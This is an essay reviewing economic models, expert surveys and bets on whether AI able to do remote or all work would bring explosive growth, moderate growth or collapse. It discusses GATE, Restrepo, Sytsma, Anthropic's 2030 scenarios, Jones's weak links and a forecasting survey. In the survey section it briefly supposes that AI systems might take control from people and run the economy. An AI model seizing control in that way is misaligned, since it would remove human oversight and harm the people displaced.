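Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) replaces the assumed doubling with investment decisions. At each moment, a planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research into better chips and software. More computing power lets AI do more tasks and puts more digital workers on each of them. Output depends on this labour, on capital and on a fixed input such as land. The model has no other source of growth, because it holds all technology outside computing constant.

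They did this partly because, for many parameter values, letting AI improve technology in general would send output towards infinity, which their method can't handle. Their growth figures may therefore be too low, but they may also be too high, because the planner knows the future and invests for society as a whole. Even under the more cautious assumptions Potlogea and Ho tried, growth in GATE becomes explosive around the point of full automation.

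In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) reaches a more general result. He assumes that AI can do every task with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing keeps growing. He divides work into bottlenecks, such as producing food and energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, such as hospitality, which need not. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work. A worker is then worth only the computing she saves, and in the long run output grows at the same rate as computing power.

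If AI also does all scientific work, output grows faster than computing power. Using Bloom's estimate of how hard ideas are to find, output grows about 1.3 times as fast, so computing power would need to grow by only 22% a year for economic growth to be explosive. Restrepo finds no runaway acceleration because he assumes that computing power grows at a steady rate. If higher output paid for more computing, growth could keep accelerating.

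Restrepo includes physical work by letting "computing power" stand for a bundle of computing and energy, and assumes that computers can control whatever machines they need. The supply of that whole bundle, not just the number of chips sold, would therefore have to grow by 22% a year. His result holds only once computers do far more work than people. Restrepo cites an estimate that all the world's computers perform 10^21 operations a second, while a human brain performs at least 10^16. On those figures, today's computers could replace at most 100,000 people.

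In their reply, *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question whether computing power can keep growing so quickly. They note that the quality-adjusted price of microprocessors fell by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Better algorithms can make up for slower hardware progress. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have, while more efficient hardware gave a 45-fold gain. But algorithms have theoretical limits too. If both kinds of progress ended, the cost of computing would rise in proportion to the amount used, and people might remain cheaper than AI for some tasks that AI could do.

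### Software that improves itself

AI might sustain progress in algorithms by doing the research itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) models a loop in which better software supplies more research labour, which improves the software further. Progress accelerates if the returns to extra research outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In one calculation, each doubling of software quality makes progress 31% faster, so the pace rises tenfold after about eight and a half doublings.

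In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improvement would go so far. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, that some part of the process will hold back the rest, and that enormous increases in computing have often brought only steady gains in performance, as in chess. The model already has a term for how quickly ideas get harder to find. His other two points are more serious, because they suggest that the returns to research could fall as AI improves, even if they are high at first.

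But explosive growth doesn't require AI to become smarter than people. Cunningham's AIs only match human workers, and output grows because there are more of them. Better software would increase their number by letting each chip run more AIs, and so would building more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this second loop, in which more capable AI raises output and higher output pays for more computing. A similar loop already operates inside AI companies, whose revenue helps pay for their next models. This loop can speed up AI progress long before it has much effect on the wider economy.

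### Land, energy and slow experiments

Land would still be limited even if the economy could build unlimited workers and machines. Cunningham agrees that land, energy and minerals would eventually hold growth back, so the question is how soon. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that towns and cities cover only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Even if output needed land in fixed proportion, it could grow about 67-fold before using all of that land, which would take 16 years at 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu also give two estimates for energy, the more accurate being that people use about 0.01% of the energy reaching the Earth from the sun.

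The effect also depends on how well other inputs can replace the scarce one. Suppose that fixed inputs earn 5% of income. If the elasticity of substitution between them and everything else is 1, as in GATE, growth slows by only about a fifth by the time workers and machines have increased a hundredfold. If the elasticity is 0.5, output can never exceed 20 times its starting level. Growth could still be explosive for a time, but it would slow as output approached that ceiling. Thompson and colleagues give rare earth minerals as an example of an input that labour can't readily supply. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of scarce inputs, including land and energy.

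A more immediate limit is how fast anyone can open mines and build power stations. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China sustained growth of about 10% a year while catching up with richer countries, with a peak of about 15%. They think AI could help double that peak rate. But China was able to copy technology and buy equipment from countries that already had it, whereas a fully automated world economy would have to produce all its own equipment while growing twice as fast as China did at its peak.

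Erdil and Besiroglu also make a rough estimate from history. Growth accelerated about thirtyfold after the start of farming before slow population growth stopped the acceleration. From that case, a simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance that a new obstacle would appear before growth rose another tenfold. They consider the true chance much lower, because labour and capital together still seem to produce returns well above the 0.68 threshold. Neither figure deserves much confidence, because there is only one past obstacle to learn from.

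The need for experiments may limit how much AI can speed up research. According to Cunningham's summary of a 2023 debate with Besiroglu in the magazine *Asterisk*, the economist Matt Clancy argued that AI would automate tasks slowly, that regulation would hold it back, and that the need for experiments would slow research. For example, a trial that follows patients for five years can't be finished sooner by using more AIs to design it. Restrepo's result for science depends on AI being able, with enough computing power, to do all scientific work, including experiments.

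Erdil and Besiroglu answer that growth could be explosive even if research stopped, because their simpler model has no technical progress. This holds only if the economy can build almost everything it needs. If slow experiments halved the effect of research, from 0.32 to 0.16, growth would still accelerate if β were 1. It would also accelerate if fixed inputs reduced β to 0.8 but research remained as productive as before. If both happened, β and the research effect would add up to 0.96, which is less than 1, and growth would stop accelerating. They assess the obstacles one by one and find each unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but several obstacles together could prevent it even if none would alone.

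According to Cunningham, Samuel Hammond challenges these models on different grounds, arguing that technology may have little room left to become more efficient and that people's wants are limited. Cunningham replies that Hammond doesn't explain why a vast increase in labour would fail to raise output, and doesn't see how limited wants are relevant. The first reply is fair, since more workers can produce more with existing technology. But limited wants could matter a great deal, because Cunningham's formula treats output as a single good that people always want more of. Thompson and colleagues note that people can have enough of some goods, and that they shift their spending towards things like health care and entertainment as they get richer.

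### Why RAND's simulation gives slower growth

A simulation by the research organisation RAND also lets AI replace all human labour but gives much lower growth. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares two versions of an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", AI systems can do any job in production or research on their own, and people can make more of them by buying computing power. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different assumptions.

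Growth averaged 5.8% a year in Agent World and 2.0% in Tool World, so full autonomy added 3.8 percentage points. The median gap was only 2.6 points, because a few runs with extremely fast growth raised the average. In about 2% of runs, Agent World grew slightly more slowly than Tool World.

Sytsma gets these results even though he assumes that each AI worker is between one and ten times as productive as a person in ordinary work, and up to twenty times as productive in research. His model also ignores limits from land, problems with AI safety, and the difficulty of moving workers between jobs. He found that the results depend most on his assumptions about how much computing an AI worker needs and how much the economy spends on computing.

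In Sytsma's most favourable runs, an AI worker needs roughly the computing that a brain would use in a year of working hours, if the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. In the least favourable runs, it needs a thousand times more. Sytsma also assumes that computing prices fall by 15% a year, which makes them 26 times lower after 20 years. If they halved every two and a half years, as Erdil and Besiroglu expect, they would be 256 times lower.

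In each run, spending on computing is a fixed share of output, between 0.3% and 10%, that doesn't rise when AI workers become more profitable. This is the sharpest contrast with GATE, whose planner immediately spends 24% of world output on AI because the returns are so high. GATE's figure is implausible as a forecast for 2025, but Sytsma's assumption becomes implausible once a machine costing a few thousand dollars can do a year's work, because investors would then have strong reason to spend more.

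The 20-year average also doesn't show how growth changes over time. An economy that grew by 2% a year for 15 years and then by 18% a year for five would average about 5.8%. Something similar happens in the runs where AI makes up at least 90% of the research workforce. By 2045, growth in those runs is far higher than in Tool World, though Sytsma variously gives the gap as more than 15, at least 25 and over 30 percentage points. If the highest figure is right, their growth is explosive by the end of the simulation.

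In most runs of Sytsma's model, however, growth stays moderate for two decades after AI becomes able to do any job, even with no law restraining it. This counts against (a) if computing stays expensive or investors remain cautious. If computing gets cheap and investors respond in proportion to the returns, the model allows much the same acceleration as the others.

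## Three scenarios to 2030 and the case for moderate growth

The models above start with AI that has already replaced every worker. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from AI company Anthropic's research institute, follows the US economy from today to January 2030 as AI takes over part of its office work. It sets out three scenarios, called modest, substantial and extreme, in which the economy ends up growing by 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year, compared with 2% without AI.

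Charles Jones, a Stanford growth economist who joined Anthropic in mid-2026, is one of the authors. Much of the case for moderate growth comes from his earlier work.

### From automated tasks to output

In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62.4% of US workers. The other group of workers includes builders, drivers and cooks.

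AI's effect on productivity depends on the share of all tasks that AI could do, how often people actually use it for them, and how much it saves each time. In the substantial scenario AI can do 30% of tasks and people use it 40% of the time, so it performs 12% of all work. The saving is 0.45 in logarithms, which means that a task done with AI is 57% more productive. Since labour earns 60% of income, productivity across the economy rises by about

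0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 3.2%

GDP rises by 8.3%, much more than this. Most of the difference comes from new capital. AI does three-quarters of its work without a person, and the machines it runs on count as capital, so investors build more of them. By 2030 the capital stock is 14% larger than it would have been.

The workers whom AI displaces then have to look for other jobs. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so when cognitive work gets cheap, demand rises for the work that AI can't do. But an office worker has trouble finding a job as an electrician. In normal times, an hour of searching in the other group is only 17% as effective as an hour in one's own. The extreme scenario lowers this to 4%. Pay for cognitive work also falls only gradually, so firms lay off people they might have kept at a lower wage.

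| In January 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
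| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, and the owners of capital receive nearly all of the gain. Korinek and colleagues calculate that restoring the income of cognitive workers would take a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined. Whether these workers mainly lose jobs or pay depends on how fast wages adjust. If wages adjusted at once, only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed, but their pay would be 42% lower than without AI.

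The growth figures depend heavily on how readily people supply capital. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher than without AI. It would be 21% higher if the capital stock responded only a third as strongly to higher returns, and 43% higher if investors supplied any amount at today's return. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde found an even wider spread in a different model of automation, with annual growth of 11.7% or 2.2% depending on how saving responds, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026).

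The paper attaches no probabilities to the scenarios, and one of its authors, Peter McCrory, told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that they are "not predetermined". Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults what they expect by 2030 and ran the answers through the model. The median result was 5.3% growth, close to the substantial scenario. This is weak evidence about AI, because the public disagrees about basic facts. About 30% of respondents thought AI would save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49% thought it would cut the time at least in half.

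The scenarios also do not cover collapse, as Korinek and colleagues acknowledge. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Builds Model to Predict Economy in 2030* noted that even the model's most extreme settings leave out human extinction, which Anthropic's head of alignment science considers more than 10% likely within a decade. So the paper bears on only the part of (a) about explosive growth.

### Past half of cognitive work

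Even in the extreme scenario, AI does slightly less than half of cognitive work. AI that could do any remote job would do more if firms used it wherever they could. It would probably also be cheaper. The extreme scenario assumes that AI makes a task about 2.2 times as productive, but an earlier Anthropic estimate from conversations with its model Claude implies a factor of about five.

How much more work it would do depends on what counts as remote. The model's cognitive occupations include nurses, surgeons and schoolteachers, who do much of their work in person. Barnett counts only 34% of tasks as remote, just above the 30% that AI performs in the extreme scenario. The next table shows GDP as a multiple of its level without AI, calculated from the model's equations, once every displaced worker has found another job. The first figure in each pair uses the paper's assumption about the supply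 of capital, and the second assumes unlimited capital at today's return.

| Work that AI does | AI as productive as in the extreme scenario | AI work costs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett's remote tasks (34% of all tasks) | 1.5 to 1.7 | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| All cognitive work (62.4%) | 2.4 to 3.6 | 5.7 to 7.1 |

These are level effects, so a 2.4-fold rise would bring explosive growth only if it happened within about three and a half years, and a 7.1-fold rise only if it happened within about eight.

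If the extreme scenario's curves continued after 2030, and displaced workers found new jobs at once, growth would peak at about 25% in the year to January 2031 and fall to about 12% three years later, as AI ran out of cognitive work to take over. With unlimited capital, growth would pass 30% for about a year. In Potlogea and Ho's default run of GATE, growth could already exceed 20% when AI does 30% of tasks.

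The extreme scenario is a problem for the claim that there is no middle, because a US economy that followed it would fall between the two outcomes in (a), and might stay there for several years. Growth of 15.4% (a log change, equal to 16.6% in ordinary terms) is far too fast to be moderate, but only about half of what counts as explosive. Unemployment of 12% would be a crisis, but output would be a third higher than without AI, so the economy would not have collapsed.

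It might not stay there for good, though. The paper stops at 2030 largely because it leaves out robots. It also leaves out most of the feedback from AI to research. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030 than it would have been without AI, and Korinek and colleagues call their estimates of this effect a likely lower bound. The paper can account for any speed-up from self-improving AI only through the AI productivity it assumes. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says that self-improving systems would probably drive the extreme scenario.

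### Weak links

Jones expects AI to raise growth slowly, mainly because of what he calls weak links. These are tasks that production can't do without, so the worst-performed one limits the result. Economists illustrate this with the O-ring, a rubber seal on the space shuttle *Challenger*. The seal went brittle in the cold in 1986 and the shuttle broke up, as it would have even if every other part had been perfect.

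His simplest example is software, which makes up about 2% of the US economy. Suppose AI made it free and unlimited. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between software and everything else, the ceiling formula from Barnett's case gives an increase in output of 1/0.98 − 1, or about 2%. The gain is small because people would still need houses, food and electricity, however much software they had.

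Jones gives a larger example in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, summarised by the journal's managing editor in *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026). If AI replaced all cognitive labour, and that labour made up half of the economy's inputs, GDP would rise by just 19%. Jones offers this as an illustration, and the result depends heavily on its assumptions. The figure fits the ceiling formula with an elasticity of 0.2. With 0.5, the value Jones and his colleagues chose for the Anthropic scenarios, the same formula gives a rise of 100%. The 19% figure also assumes that the people who used to do the cognitive work contribute nothing elsewhere.

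Jones's historical evidence is stronger. Computing power has become about 100 million times more plentiful since the early 1970s, while US growth has stayed near 2% a year. Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, makes a similar point about older technologies in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). In the mid-19th century, paying for an hour of good reading light took three hours of work, and by the late 20th it took less than half a second. Yet electricity generation is now about 2% of British GDP, and printing is 0.5%. When a technology succeeds completely, its output gets so cheap that people spend very little on it, and growth has to come from elsewhere.

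But computers, light and printing each took over a limited set of tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure what happens as the set expands. They found that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each does. They then asked how much US productivity would have grown if no further task had passed from people to machines after 1950, while the machines already in use went on improving as they did. The answer was that 87% of the growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. (They identified the tasks by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they call this measurement "heroic", so the 87% is approximate.)

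This result supports Jones's view that improving machines has little effect while people still do the tasks around them. But it also implies that most growth comes from automating more tasks, and AI that can do any remote job would automate an enormous number at once.

In Jones and Tonetti's projections, automation produces ideas and those ideas produce more automation, but the feedback is slow. If AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been fastest, incomes become infinite in about 2060. Growth explodes when machines take over the last of the weak links, the tasks that hold back total output. The infinite incomes result from the model having no built-in limit on growth and shouldn't be taken literally.

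So growth in this model is slow mostly because automating everything takes a long time, and critics have concentrated on that. In Jones's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects automation to happen sooner, raising growth to at least 30% by then. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that new ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas firms would have strong reasons to aim their research at the bottlenecks. The model also has no digital workers whose numbers grow with investment. It relies on slow-growing human labour for whatever machines can't yet do, and AI might change that. Coey admits that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

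Weak links are less reassuring about collapse. In the working-paper version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones warns that they may speed up the risks of AI even as they slow the benefits, because breaking one link can bring down a whole chain. Someone could use AI to hack the financial system even if it were good at nothing else. If Jones is right, weak links make explosive growth less likely but some kinds of disaster more likely, and either would be enough for (a).

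### Five conditions for double-digit growth

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI's abilities are already exploding, but in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) they argue that economic growth above 10% in advanced economies is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, and have also bet that US growth will stay below 15%.

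They begin by asking readers to work out how large an economy would become at a given growth rate. At 16.6% a year, for instance, it would be a hundred times as large in 30 years. This is a useful check on people who cite growth rates carelessly, but it isn't evidence against high rates.

Moll and Imas don't claim that theory rules out an explosion. They show that even an undergraduate growth model produces one with innocuous-looking numbers. Their argument is that such models quietly assume five things, all of which would have to hold:

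- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates, and not on messy jobs, personal relationships or scarce physical goods.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
- Technology itself improves explosively because AI automates research.

A list like this is persuasive partly because conditions that are each likely can be unlikely to all hold. Five independent conditions that each have a 70% chance of holding have only a 17% chance of all holding. But the conditions here are not independent, because an AI good enough to automate the whole economy quickly would very probably automate research too.

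Not all five conditions are necessary, either. The extreme scenario reaches 15.4% growth with almost no contribution from research, and Erdil and Besiroglu's simpler model reaches 30% with none. The condition about cyberattacks is also easier to meet than it sounds. A single disaster, however large, lowers output once. To keep growth below 10% every year when it would otherwise be 15%, attacks would have to destroy about an extra 5% of output each year, on top of the previous year's losses. That could happen if attackers kept gaining on defenders, but the result would be closer to collapse than to the calm baseline of 4–5% growth.

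The third condition covers both demand and investment. If households that lose their wages can't buy what AI produces, the economy could collapse. Investment appears to matter a lot in both the Anthropic model and Fernández-Villaverde's. High returns would attract capital, but money that a country's citizens prefer to spend isn't available to build power stations.

The argument therefore rests mostly on the first two conditions. The second is the weak-link problem again, seen from the buyer's side. If AI-made goods double every year but account for only 5% of spending, they add at most about five percentage points to measured growth. The first condition is about adoption.

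### Slow adoption

The best-known case for slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between what AI can do, the products built on it, and people's use of those products. Laboratories can improve AI's capabilities very quickly, but adoption depends on how fast people, organisations and laws change, and is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

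Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. For almost 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little to raise measured productivity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor gained hardly anything. The gains came when they rebuilt their factories around production lines, which required new buildings, new skills and new ways of managing people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar path, and they expect people to spend a growing share of their work supervising it.

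Cunningham replies with a calculation. Potential output is what the economy could produce if it fully used the available technology. Suppose actual output catches up with it so slowly that half of any gap takes 20 years to close, which is slow even by historical standards. About 3.5% of the gap then closes each year. Suppose also that potential output doubles every year, as in his thought experiment about AIs that can do every human task. If both start at 1, and 3.5% of the gap at the start of each year closes during that year, the result is as follows.

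| Year | Potential output at start | Actual output at end | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.04 | 4% |
| 3 | 4 | 1.14 | 10% |
| 4 | 8 | 1.38 | 21% |
| 5 | 16 | 1.89 | 37% |
| 6 | 32 | 2.94 | 56% |

In this calculation, a lag in adoption delays explosive growth but does almost nothing to prevent it. Actual output reaches twice its starting level early in the sixth year. In the long run it doubles every year, even though the economy never produces more than a few per cent of what it could. Even if only 1% of the gap closed each year, output would reach twice its starting level in the seventh year.

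The first of the calculation's two weak points is the assumption that adoption keeps pace with the gap. In the sixth year, closing 3.5% of the gap means adding more output than the whole economy produced at the start. Historical lags come from periods when potential output grew by a few per cent a year, so they can't show that people would close the same fraction of a gap thirty times the size of the economy. If adoption is limited by how fast builders can put up factories or how many firms can reorganise in a year, it makes more sense to measure it as a percentage of what already exists, and growth could then stay well below 30% for a long time. Cunningham would answer that such a large gap creates huge profits for anyone who closes it, that new firms don't have to reorganise, and that AI can do the planning. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither includes an estimate of how fast the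 gap would close.

The other weak point matters more for AI that can do only remote work. In the table, potential output doubles every year because AI workers multiply and robots let them do every kind of work. Without the robots, potential output rises once and then levels off. If it rose 2.4-fold, closing 3.5% of the gap each year would add about 5% to output in the first year and slightly less each year after that. If it rose 7.1-fold, which requires free AI that does all cognitive work, the same pace would add 21% in the first year and less than 10% by the sixth. Growth would not be explosive in either case. Slow adoption is therefore a good argument for moderate growth while people still do the physical work, but a poor one once machines can do that too.

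### Which objections accept the premise

Cunningham's reply to weak-link arguments is that if some task still needs a person, AI can't yet do everything people can, so the objection is about when such AI will arrive. He suspects that Jones and others expect modest growth because they think it is decades away.

That is correct for Cunningham's AI, which also does physical tasks, but for remote-capable AI it depends on which task is the weak link. Jones writes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but that people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Those decisions are remote tasks. Expecting people to keep making them means denying that remote-capable AI will exist, which is not a reason to reject (a). The same goes for the 2.5% growth that Jones and Tonetti project for 2075, since they assume that automation continues at roughly its historical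 pace. Narayanan and Kapoor's supervisors are a mixed case. AI that needs supervision because it makes mistakes people would catch isn't yet remote-capable, but companies or courts may insist on a human supervisor even for AI that is, and growth may then still be slow.

AI that can do every remote job could still leave physical work such as bricklaying, nursing and mining to people. This objection accepts the premise in full, and it is the strongest reason to expect less than explosive growth. It also counts against (b), because the difficulty of building robots would restrain growth without government action for as long as that difficulty lasts.

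People's preference for human company could also keep growth moderate even if AI could do any remote job, and robots would not remove that preference. Coyle predicts that as machine-made output becomes almost free, value will shift towards trust, relationships and things made by hand. Cunningham replies that this would change workers' share of total income, but the output of every other good would keep doubling. He adds that the trend of the past 200 years has been in the opposite direction. People once went to local furniture-makers and musicians, but now they buy furniture from catalogues and listen to recordings.

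The preference for human workers would have to be strong to keep growth moderate. Erdil and Besiroglu's limit on the rise in output is 1/*f*², where *f* is now the share of work that customers reserve for people. If people insisted on a human for half of everything they buy, output could rise at most fourfold. Spread over 16 years, that is about 9% a year, just within the moderate range. If they insisted on a human for only a tenth, the limit would be a hundredfold. Many people would pay extra for a human nurse or teacher, but far fewer would do so for a human accountant or care who assembled their car.

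## A survey of experts and a bet on 15% growth

Forecasts of growth depend partly on judgments that can't be settled by a model, such as how quickly firms would adopt AI and how strongly customers would prefer human workers. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports such judgments from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the US public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average.

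### Growth if AI surpasses people at most tasks

Karger and colleagues described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all of those that take up to five days.

In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. No freelance programmer, bookkeeper, paralegal or call-centre worker can outperform it, and AI researchers finish years of work in days, weeks or months. A single AI agent can write a prizewinning novel, turn it into a film and negotiate both contracts. Robots can fix the plumbing in any home in the world and do the most delicate factory work. The AI must be as reliable as a professional and cost no more than a professional's pay.

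This scenario goes beyond AI that can do any remote job, because it includes most physical work. That mostly removes the best reason to expect moderate growth, which is that people would still have to do the physical work. But the scenario describes what AI can do, and leaves open how much people use it and how many robots there are. Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that regulation, social norms and slow integration could all delay the use of AI.

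On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. The table shows each group's median forecasts of average US growth from 2045 to 2049. Respondents thought growth had a 10% chance of falling below their low forecast and a 10% chance of exceeding their high one.

| Group | Low forecast, all scenarios | Low forecast, rapid scenario | Middle forecast, rapid scenario | High forecast, rapid scenario |
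|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 0.4% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| AI experts | 1.2% | 2.3% | 5.3% | 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 1.0% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| Public | 1.0% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Taking all scenarios together, the economists expected 2.5% growth, so rapid progress would add only one percentage point. By 2050, that extra point would make the US economy about 25% larger than it would otherwise be. No group's median forecast comes near 30% growth.

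The questions could have missed a burst of growth, because they covered 2025–2029 and 2045–2049 but not the years between. An economy that grew tenfold in the 2030s and then settled down might well be growing by 3.5% in the late 2040s. The economists probably didn't have this in mind, judging by their other answers. Under the rapid scenario, they expected the median household to earn about $100,000 in 2050 after inflation, only 24% more than in 2023. They also expected workers to receive 45% of all income, which would be about eight times what workers earn today if output had risen tenfold.

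Only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, and just two of the 69 economists came from a group chosen for their prominence. Weighting the economists' answers to match the people invited lowered their growth forecast for the rapid scenario from 4.0% to 3.5%. A separate panel that answered a shorter version in February 2026 gave similar results. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey, but still expected growth of only 4.0% if it happened.

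### Could moderate medians hide two extremes?

Someone can accept (a) and still give a moderate median forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives collapse a 30% chance, explosive growth 30% and moderate growth 40%. Her median forecast is moderate, but she thinks there is a 60% chance of an extreme outcome. Cunningham reports that a few people defended their moderate forecasts similarly, saying that AGI could either raise or lower GDP.

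The low and high forecasts make it possible to check this. Anyone who accepts (a) gives the two extremes a combined chance of more than 50%, and so must give at least one of them more than 25%. That extreme would appear in their low or high forecast, since only 10% of the probability lies beyond each. Karger and colleagues told respondents to enter −100% if human economic activity ceased.

For the rapid scenario, three-quarters of the economists gave a low forecast of 0% or more, and three-quarters gave a high forecast of 10% or less. At least half must have done both, and their forecasts are incompatible with (a), at least for the United States. The same is true of at least half of the AI experts, with 1% and 16% in place of 0% and 10%.

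Cunningham also points out that respondents give little weight to economic collapse. Their low forecasts are higher under the rapid scenario than across all scenarios for every group except the superforecasters, whose low forecast for the late 2040s is 1.0% in both cases. If respondents saw rapid progress as a gamble between boom and collapse, their low forecasts should be lower under the rapid scenario.

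But "not much" could still mean several per cent. Someone who thought that rapid progress raised the chance of extinction from almost nothing to 8% could have raised their low forecast, because growth would be faster in the other 92% of cases. Some economists mentioned existential risk, war and social collapse in their written reasons, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

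Growth forecasts can also miss some kinds of collapse. If output halved in 2035 and then began growing again, growth in the late 2040s could look normal. AI systems that had taken control from people might also run a fast-growing economy. A few respondents with the highest growth forecasts wrote that by then US GDP might mean little, or the United States might no longer exist.

### Why economists and AI developers disagree

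In 2025 Cunningham had argued that people who disagree about AI and growth mostly disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They pooled the economists' forecasts for the late 2040s and calculated how much of the variation came from each source:

- 75% came from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario.
- 19% came from economists expecting different growth in the same scenario.
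- 5% came from each economist's uncertainty about which scenario would happen.
- 0.3% came from economists giving the scenarios different probabilities.

Disagreement about the effects of AI therefore mattered roughly sixty times as much as disagreement about its arrival.

This is partly arithmetic. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a chance of about 7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. That gap changes expected growth by only 0.13 percentage points if the scenario adds one point to growth, but by about four points if it adds 30. In a worked example from Karger and colleagues, two forecasters both expect much faster growth under rapid progress but give it chances of 40% and 10%. Their disagreement about whether rapid progress will happen matters more than three times as much as their disagreement about its effects. So the finding depends on most economists in the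 survey expecting even very capable AI to add little to growth.

Some of the disagreement about economic effects may also come from different assumptions about AI. The scenarios stop at the end of 2030, so economists who agree on the scenario can still imagine very different AI in 2045. But the split is much the same in the forecasts for 2025–2029, which later progress can't affect. Respondents may also have read the rapid scenario differently. Their written reasons suggest that those who departed from it usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. The AI they imagined would then be closer to AI that can do any remote job, for which moderate growth is easier to defend. Karger and colleagues think these departures had a limited effect on the result.

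The AI experts also disagreed among themselves. Under rapid progress, the middle half expected growth between 3.1% and 10%, compared with 3.0% to 4.5% for the economists. Nearly half of these experts work on AI policy at think tanks and similar organisations, so their median may not represent developers' views.

In their written reasons, the economists relied heavily on history. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and some economists pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. They also expected ageing populations, trade wars and slow construction of power plants to hold growth back. Respondents who forecast the highest growth tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles.

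These reasons stem from a disagreement about what AI resembles. If it resembles electricity, it makes workers more productive, and past inventions are the best guide to its effects. But many believers in explosive growth think it resembles a workforce that companies can manufacture, which would make past inventions a poor guide because none of them could replace most workers. Cunningham, who has worked in both economics and AI, expects his economist friends to find the case for explosive growth obviously wrong and his AI friends to find it obviously right.

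The comparison with electricity is hard to defend for the rapid scenario. Cunningham notes that the scenario describes AI in 2030, which leaves another twenty years for it to improve and spread. If potential output were doubling every year, slow adoption alone would not keep growth at 3.5% for that long. The economists must also be assuming that potential output would grow much more slowly, perhaps because robots and power stations would stay scarce, or that firms could use only a small part of it. Or they may have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed beside the question, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge. So although the survey is strong evidence that most economists reject (a), it is much weaker evidence that they are right.

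### Betting on explosive growth

Matthew Barnett, who estimated the gains from automating remote work, has made two bets on explosive growth, with stakes priced in July 2023. He wins both if world output rises at least 30% above its previous yearly peak in a single year before 2043. That matches the threshold for explosive growth, though one such year would not show that the growth was sustained. Ted Sanders staked $4,000 against Barnett's $1,000, and Barnett also wins that bet if world energy use jumps by 30%. The economist Bryan Caplan staked $2,000 against Barnett's $500. All the stakes are in stock-market funds because, as Caplan explains in *Explosive Growth Bet*, a fixed $2,000 would be trivial by 2043 if Barnett were right.

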